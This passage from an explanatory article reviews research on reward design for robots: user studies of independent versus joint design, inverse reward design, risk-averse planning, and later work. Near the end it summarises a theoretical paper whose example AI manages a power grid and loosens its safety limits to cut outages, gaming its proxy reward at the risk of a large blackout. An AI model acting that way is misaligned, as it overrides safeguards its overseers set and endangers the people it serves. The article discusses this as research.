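Independent design was faster overall and led to lower regret across the four categories. The reduction in regret was significant when the feasible sets were large (p < .0001), but smaller and not significant when they were small. Ratner and colleagues conclude that designing for a single environment with a very small feasible set can be almost as hard as designing jointly. Regret was also lower to begin with in these environments, which may have left less room for improvement.

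The evidence about set size comes from only four sets of environments, one per category, so anything else unusual about a set could look like an effect of its size.

### How many features and how many environments?

Another study, also with 80 participants, varied how many of the five terrains appeared in each environment, from two to five. Ratner and colleagues predicted that independent design would have no advantage at either extreme. With all five present, the designer has to think about every weight in every environment, as in joint design. With only two, the trade-off is so simple that joint design is easy too.

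The results were largely consistent. Independent design did better than joint design with three or four terrains per environment, and about the same with two or five. The ease ratings gave the clearest evidence. The four terrain counts and two processes make eight conditions and 28 possible pairwise comparisons, so some are likely to look significant by chance. After a correction for this, independent design still had significantly higher ease ratings with three terrains (p < .0001) and four (p < .02). The differences in time and regret were not significant after the correction, although narrower tests that compared only the two processes at each number of terrains supported them.

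The last study varied the number of training environments. The researchers started with the five from the main grid study and removed or added environments to make sets of three, seven and nine, again with 20 participants for each number. They had no firm prediction, because more environments make joint design harder but also give the independent designer more separate tasks.

Independent design had lower regret (p < .01) and higher ease ratings (p < .0001) across sets of three, five, seven and nine environments. It was significantly faster only with five. With 20 people per group, the study could have missed a time saving at the other sizes, but its results give an engineer with nine environments little reason to expect to finish sooner. Engineers often have far more than nine, and Ratner and colleagues wanted to study how to choose a useful subset.

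In the sensitivity studies, independent design took 25.7% less time and led to 43.6% less regret on average, compared with 51.4% and 69.8% in the main studies. One likely reason is that the main grid study used conditions that suited the method, with five environments that were each missing some terrains.

Ratner and colleagues softened their overall claim between the two versions of their abstract. They wrote in the June 2018 preprint that independent design "outperforms" the standard process, but in the conference proceedings they wrote that it "compares favorably", which better fits the mixed results of the sensitivity studies. In both versions, they describe the method as faster and easier to use, and say it works best when the problem can be split into simpler parts. The detailed results come from the preprint, as the proceedings abstract contains no figures.

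### Would professionals have needed the help?

The participants were online workers, and professional reward designers might find the joint task easier. Later studies suggest that professionals also struggle with reward design, though those studies did not compare joint with independent design.

In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error to collect reward. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 experts in the field to write a reward for a simple grid game. A simulated creature has to stay fed for as many steps as possible, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty. The experts chose just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. Even so, 53% wrote a reward whose best strategy differed significantly from the one they intended.

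One cause was that the experts tended to judge how good each situation was by itself, while the learning algorithm adds up rewards over time. For example, if being hungry but not thirsty earns at least as much as being fed, the best strategy is to stay at the water and keep drinking. This mistake happens within a single environment, so designing for one environment at a time would not prevent it. Ratner's participants could notice such a mistake more easily because they could see the planned path and compare it with the target. Booth's experts also had to choose and train a learning algorithm, so bad behaviour could come from the training as well as the reward.

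Booth and colleagues think their findings support treating a written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, as inverse reward design does.

Tuning weights is also slow work for professionals. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to tune eight weights for a simulated spacecraft landing. They worked from video clips showing which landings another person preferred, so they too were designing for someone else's wishes. Five of them saw only the total reward that their weights gave each clip. They adjusted the weights an average of 50 times, and software trained on their final rewards landed the spacecraft on the pad in 20% of trials. The other six also saw a score for how well their reward matched the stated preferences. They made an average of 44 adjustments, and the success rate was 63%.

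Muslimani and colleagues assigned each practitioner to only one of the two conditions, so that practice in one could not affect performance in the other. The groups were small, so the 63% and 20% are rough estimates.

Ratner and colleagues planned to study independent design with people who decide for themselves what the robot should do. A later study, *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), asked 14 robotics experts to design rewards for the driving behaviour they personally preferred, but it compared ways of choosing the training environments.

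## How far does the method help when a reward is wrong, and who built on it?

Ratner and colleagues explain that independent reward design makes a good reward easier to write, while inverse reward design (IRD) protects a robot from a reward that may already be wrong. In their example for IRD, a designer tests a self-driving car only in clear weather and never specifies that it should slow down on a wet road. IRD with risk-averse planning would make the car cautious in the rain.

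A reward that is easier to write is also more likely to be right. But the 2018 studies only rearranged familiar terrains and objects, so the lower regret shows how well the method balances known features. The studies didn't test how the robot would behave around something the designer never considered.

### Planning with an average

Planning with the posterior mean can lead the robot to take a risk that its designer would probably reject. In the invented example with rooms A and B, the posterior assigns a probability of 0.785 to a vase weight of 3 and 0.215 to a weight of 0.5. Suppose the robot enters a new room where the direct route is 4 m long, including 2 m near the vase, and the detour is 9.2 m long and doesn't pass near anything.

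| Vase weight | Cost of direct route | Cost of detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 9.2 | direct |
| 3 (true) | 10 | 9.2 | detour |
| 2.46 (posterior mean) | 8.92 | 9.2 | direct |

The robot takes the direct route, although the posterior makes it 78.5% likely that the designer would prefer the detour. The direct route is better on average because it scores 4.2 higher than the detour if the weight is 0.5 and only 0.8 lower if the weight is 3. A risk-averse planner would still choose the detour, because the direct route's penalty could be 10.

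A risk-averse planner could use the same posterior without any change to how people write the rewards, though Ratner and colleagues did not test this. How much it would help depends on the robot's features. Suppose the new room has a lit candle and there were none in training. If the designer's list of features includes closeness to flames, the weight on that feature is still uncertain, and a risk-averse planner will keep away from the candle if the prior allows for a large penalty. Without such a feature, even a risk-averse planner will ignore the candle. The arm in the 2018 study had no feature for flames, so no choice of weights could have made it avoid one.

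### The same mistake in every room

Treating the rewards as independent evidence works well when the designer makes an occasional mistake, because correct rewards in other rooms can outweigh it, but it works badly when the designer repeats the same mistake.

Suppose the designer checks every room on a screen that shows the arm from above, which makes the robot's hand look safely distant when it passes close to someone's face. The true person weight is 4, but in several rooms like B the designer writes a reward that sends the robot past the person. With $\beta=1$, each such reward is about 49 times as probable under a person weight of 1 as under a weight of 4. Two such rewards together favor the weight of 1 by about 2,400 to 1, and five favor it by about 280 million to 1.

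The table compares this with a model that allows a 5% chance of a fault affecting every room and always producing the wrong route.

| Rooms with the mistake | Probability of the true weight, assuming independence | Probability of the true weight, allowing for a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.070 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.060 |
| 5 | 0.000000004 | 0.083 |

If the designer's single reward in joint design contained the same mistake, the robot would also go past the person, so independent design need not make its behaviour worse. But the mistake weakens any safeguard that relies on uncertainty. If a risk-averse planner drew 1,000 samples from the posterior, about 20 would have the true weight after one mistaken room, and almost certainly none would after five, so the planner would not plan cautiously. Risk-averse planning therefore works well when a feature is missing,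 which leaves the posterior wide, but poorly when a mistake is repeated, which makes the posterior narrow and wrong.

Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 would leave the true weight with a probability of 0.17 after five mistaken rooms. But it would also discount correct rewards, which sent the robot down the wrong route in the earlier example.

The 2018 experiments provide little evidence about such mistakes, because participants worked towards a given trajectory and could not bring the same wrong idea of good behaviour to every environment.

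### Rewards that conflict

Proxies conflict when no single reward explains the behaviour they produce, so proxies with different weights, like those for rooms A and B, do not necessarily conflict.

Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, study this problem for two rewards that apply to the same environment. In their example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. One algorithm infers a reward from her words and another from her choices, and at least one infers a wrong reward with high confidence. Every candidate reward is improbable under at least one of the two likelihoods, so if a third algorithm multiplies them, every product is small. Normalizing the products still gives a posterior, but probably a meaningless one.

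Their alternative, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, mixes behaviours instead of multiplying probabilities. It simulates some trajectories from a robot following one reward and some from a robot following the other, then uses inverse reinforcement learning to find a single reward that explains the mixture. Repeating this with different proportions gives a range of possible rewards. Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove that following any of these rewards earns at least as much true reward, on average, as following the worse of the two originals. The proof assumes that the robot plans with the same degree of randomness as the algorithm does.

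They tested the method in a small simulated kitchen where flour can become either pasta or dough, and dough can become either cake or toast. One reward strongly favoured cake and the other toast, and both mildly favoured pasta. With the basic method, the robot made dough, which kept cake and toast possible but ruled out pasta. A variant that also mixes the weights feature by feature left the flour alone, because the person might really have wanted pasta. The variant is safer if both rewards are wrong, but it makes less use of what the rewards agree on.

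Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge that relying on agreement is a problem when both rewards favour the same bad behaviour, which also happens with the overhead screen. They cite Ratner's work with Xu on learning from demonstrations but not the 2018 paper on reward design.

### Which environments should the designer see?

In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan took up a question that Ratner and colleagues had left open, which was how to choose a few useful environments from a very large set. Engineers usually tune a reward on typical cases, find a case where it fails, and revise it. He and Dragan wanted software to find such cases before anyone uses the robot. They credit the 2018 paper with showing that independent design is less of a burden, and their method allows either independent or joint design. They also thank Ratner for feedback.

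The algorithm suggests the environment $M$ with the highest expected information gain:

$$f(M)=H(\theta\mid D)-\mathbb{E}\big[H(\theta\mid D,\tilde\theta_M)\big]$$

Here $D$ is the set of rewards and environments so far, and $\tilde\theta_M$ is the reward that the designer might write for $M$. The entropy $H$ measures how uncertain the algorithm is about the true weights. The formula is the current uncertainty minus the uncertainty expected after the designer's next answer.

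In the invented example, before the designer has written any rewards, the expected gain is 0.47 bits for room A and 0.66 bits for room B, so the algorithm would start with B. If the designer's reward for B produces the detour, a second room just like B would have an expected gain of only 0.33 bits, so the algorithm would choose A next.

To keep the calculation manageable, He and Dragan look only one environment ahead and assume that the designer will answer with the true reward. For each suggestion, the algorithm considers only 64 randomly chosen candidate environments and represents the posterior by 500 sets of weights, which makes 32,000 planning problems. Solving them took about four minutes because the simulator could plan hundreds of trajectories at once. Planning them one at a time would have taken about three and a half hours at the speed He and Dragan report.

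#### Results in simulated driving

The robot's car had to merge into the left lane of a three-lane road with two other cars and two traffic cones. The reward had six features, including speed, control effort and closeness to other cars. About 274,000 starting positions were available for designing the reward. Another 91,000, with the other cars in a narrower range around the robot's car, represented the situations in which the reward would later be used.

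He and Dragan first used simulated designers, so that they knew the true reward. Their algorithm led to lower regret than choosing environments at random or choosing the most crowded ones, in both the independent and joint modes (p < .05). It also found environments where the current reward did especially badly. In one, the robot's car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other cars, although a simple measure of crowding would have rated the road as easy.

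The simulated designers were very error-prone. As the number of environments grew, He and Dragan made the designers less accurate, because otherwise their rewards quickly came close to the true one. The advantage may therefore be smaller for a careful designer with only six weights to set.

He and Dragan then recruited 14 robotics experts from their own institution. The experts had ten minutes to get used to the features, then designed rewards over four rounds with each way of choosing environments. With no known true reward, He and Dragan counted violations of seven rules, such as colliding, leaving the road or braking too hard. Rewards designed with their algorithm's suggestions led to the fewest violations on average. The experts also rated the suggested environments as more likely to expose bad behaviour than the crowded ones. In some of the highest-rated cases, the car narrowly missed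 another car without breaking any of the rules, so an engineer who searched only for violations would have overlooked them.

The study supports choosing environments by information gain, though with few experts and a simple simulator.

#### What the algorithm can miss

The algorithm needs a realistic collection of environments to choose from. According to He and Dragan, it works best when this collection covers everything the robot will meet later, and unanticipated failures can occur when it does not. They also have no proof that the algorithm will find the cases where a reward fails.

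If a suggested environment shows the designer that a feature is missing, the designer can add it. The algorithm then infers the weights again from all the earlier rewards, with the new feature included. This improves on a fixed list of features, but the designer still has to notice the omission, and the collection of environments has to contain one that reveals it.

A repeated mistake would be harder to catch. After five rooms with the overhead screen, the posterior puts almost all its probability on a low person weight. The expected gain from testing that weight in another room is close to zero, so the algorithm would choose rooms that test something else.

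### Dividing by question or by feature

Researchers have also broken reward design into smaller parts in other ways. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), Mindermann, Shah and colleagues keep one training environment and ask the designer a series of questions about it. Hadfield-Menell co-wrote the paper, but it does not cite his 2018 paper with Ratner.

In an example from Mindermann and colleagues, Alice designs a reward for software that buys plane tickets. She dislikes stops and overnight flights. The best flight in training is a direct daytime one for $7, and her reward gets the software to choose it without penalising overnight flights. IRD can learn from this reward only that the $7 flight is best. They would instead have her choose between two rewards, one that makes the software pick a $6 overnight flight and one that makes it pick an $8 daytime flight. Neither is her favourite,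 but her choice shows how much she dislikes flying at night.

Mindermann and colleagues' software can also have the designer set a few weights while it fixes the rest. In tests with 20 features, choosing from small sets of rewards led to lower regret than ordinary IRD after as few as five questions, although larger sets did better at first. All the designers were simulated, so the tests don't show whether people find such questions easy. The method also cannot infer the weight of a feature absent from the training environment. Mindermann and colleagues suggested choosing environments actively to reduce this problem, as He and Dragan later did.

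In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) divide the problem by feature. They also call this "divide and conquer", and Tomlin and Dragan are co-authors, but they do not cite the 2018 paper either.

Independent reward design assumes that someone has already defined features, such as closeness to a vase or a person, as numbers. Bobu and colleagues let a person teach the robot a feature by moving its arm. For example, if the robot should not carry coffee over a laptop, the person starts with the robot's hand above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable. The feature should weaken throughout this movement, so a single movement gives a neural network many comparisons between positions. After a few such movements, the robot can use demonstrations or corrections to learn how much the feature matters.

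This could help with the candle. In one version of the method, the robot detects when the features it knows don't account for a person's correction, and asks the person to teach it the missing one. In tests with a real robot arm, the learned features closely matched the intended ones. Rewards built from features taught from scratch were usually better than those from a network that learned everything at once from demonstrations. The advantage was less clear when beginners taught the features in a simulator.

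### Reception and current work

The 2018 paper has had little visible influence. Its clearest direct successor is He and Dragan's paper, and much of the related work developed from IRD without drawing on the 2018 paper. The AI safety community did notice some of Ratner's other research at the time. *The Alignment Newsletter #11* (rohinmshah, 2018), the 18 June 2018 issue of a regular digest of safety research, summarises Ratner's paper with Xu but does not list the one on reward design. Its author suggests that training from scratch outperformed two of the other methods in the study with Xu because, like Xu and colleagues' own algorithm, it assumed a particular model of how experts behave, and the researchers had probably used the same model to generate the demonstrations.

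Researchers are still working on making rewards easier to write. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, propose a process for people without expertise. The person first explains why each goal matters. Someone who wants a car to avoid tolls, for example, probably wants a cheap trip, so the reward should measure the trip's cost. The next steps remove redundant measurements and set the weights based on the person's choices between pairs of imagined outcomes. Each choice rules out part of the remaining range of weights.

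Shi and Knox do not cite the 2018 paper, and they have not tested their process with people. The process treats every answer as correct, much like a model with infinite $\beta$, so one mistaken answer can permanently exclude the true weights. Later answers would not contradict the mistaken one, because the process chooses questions for which either answer is consistent with all earlier answers.

Other researchers have language models write the reward. *Debate2Create* (2025) has a model consider the strengths and weaknesses of a robot's body, then write reward code that suits it, guided by earlier attempts. *Hyperagents* (2026) includes robot reward design among the tasks for software agents that improve their own code. *RDA* (2026) presents an agent for designing rewards and cites several earlier systems of this kind, including one for the racing game Gran Turismo.

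Language models that write rewards could take over much of the tedious tuning that Ratner and colleagues wanted to reduce, but their rewards are still proxies for what a person wants. An engineer could have a model write a separate reward for each environment and combine them with Ratner's method, which does not require a human designer. But if the model makes an error about the task in one environment, it might well make the same error in all of them, and the posterior would then put high probability on a wrong reward.

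In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study theoretically what happens when a very capable AI system pursues a fixed proxy reward based only on outcomes. They give conditions under which this leads to disaster unless the designer supplies an enormous amount of information about the true reward. In their example, an AI system managing a power grid is rewarded for reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the system loosens the safety limits that trigger them and risks a much larger blackout.

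Marklund and colleagues' lower bound on the information is the product of two quantities. One grows with the number of bits needed to identify a safe outcome. The other is roughly the number of safe outcomes the designer must list before one of them is achievable. They argue that a single outcome could take terabytes to describe and that the list could run to millions or billions. Their main theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. They also extend it to allow similar outcomes to have the same value, and argue that the amount of information needed would still be prohibitive.

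The robots in the 2018 studies had four or five reward weights and could do little besides choose a path, so they are much simpler than the systems in this theory. Marklund and colleagues cite neither IRD nor the 2018 paper, but one remedy they propose is that the system keep updating its reward while it works and ask the designer about outcomes it is unsure of. The software by He and Dragan does something similar during design.
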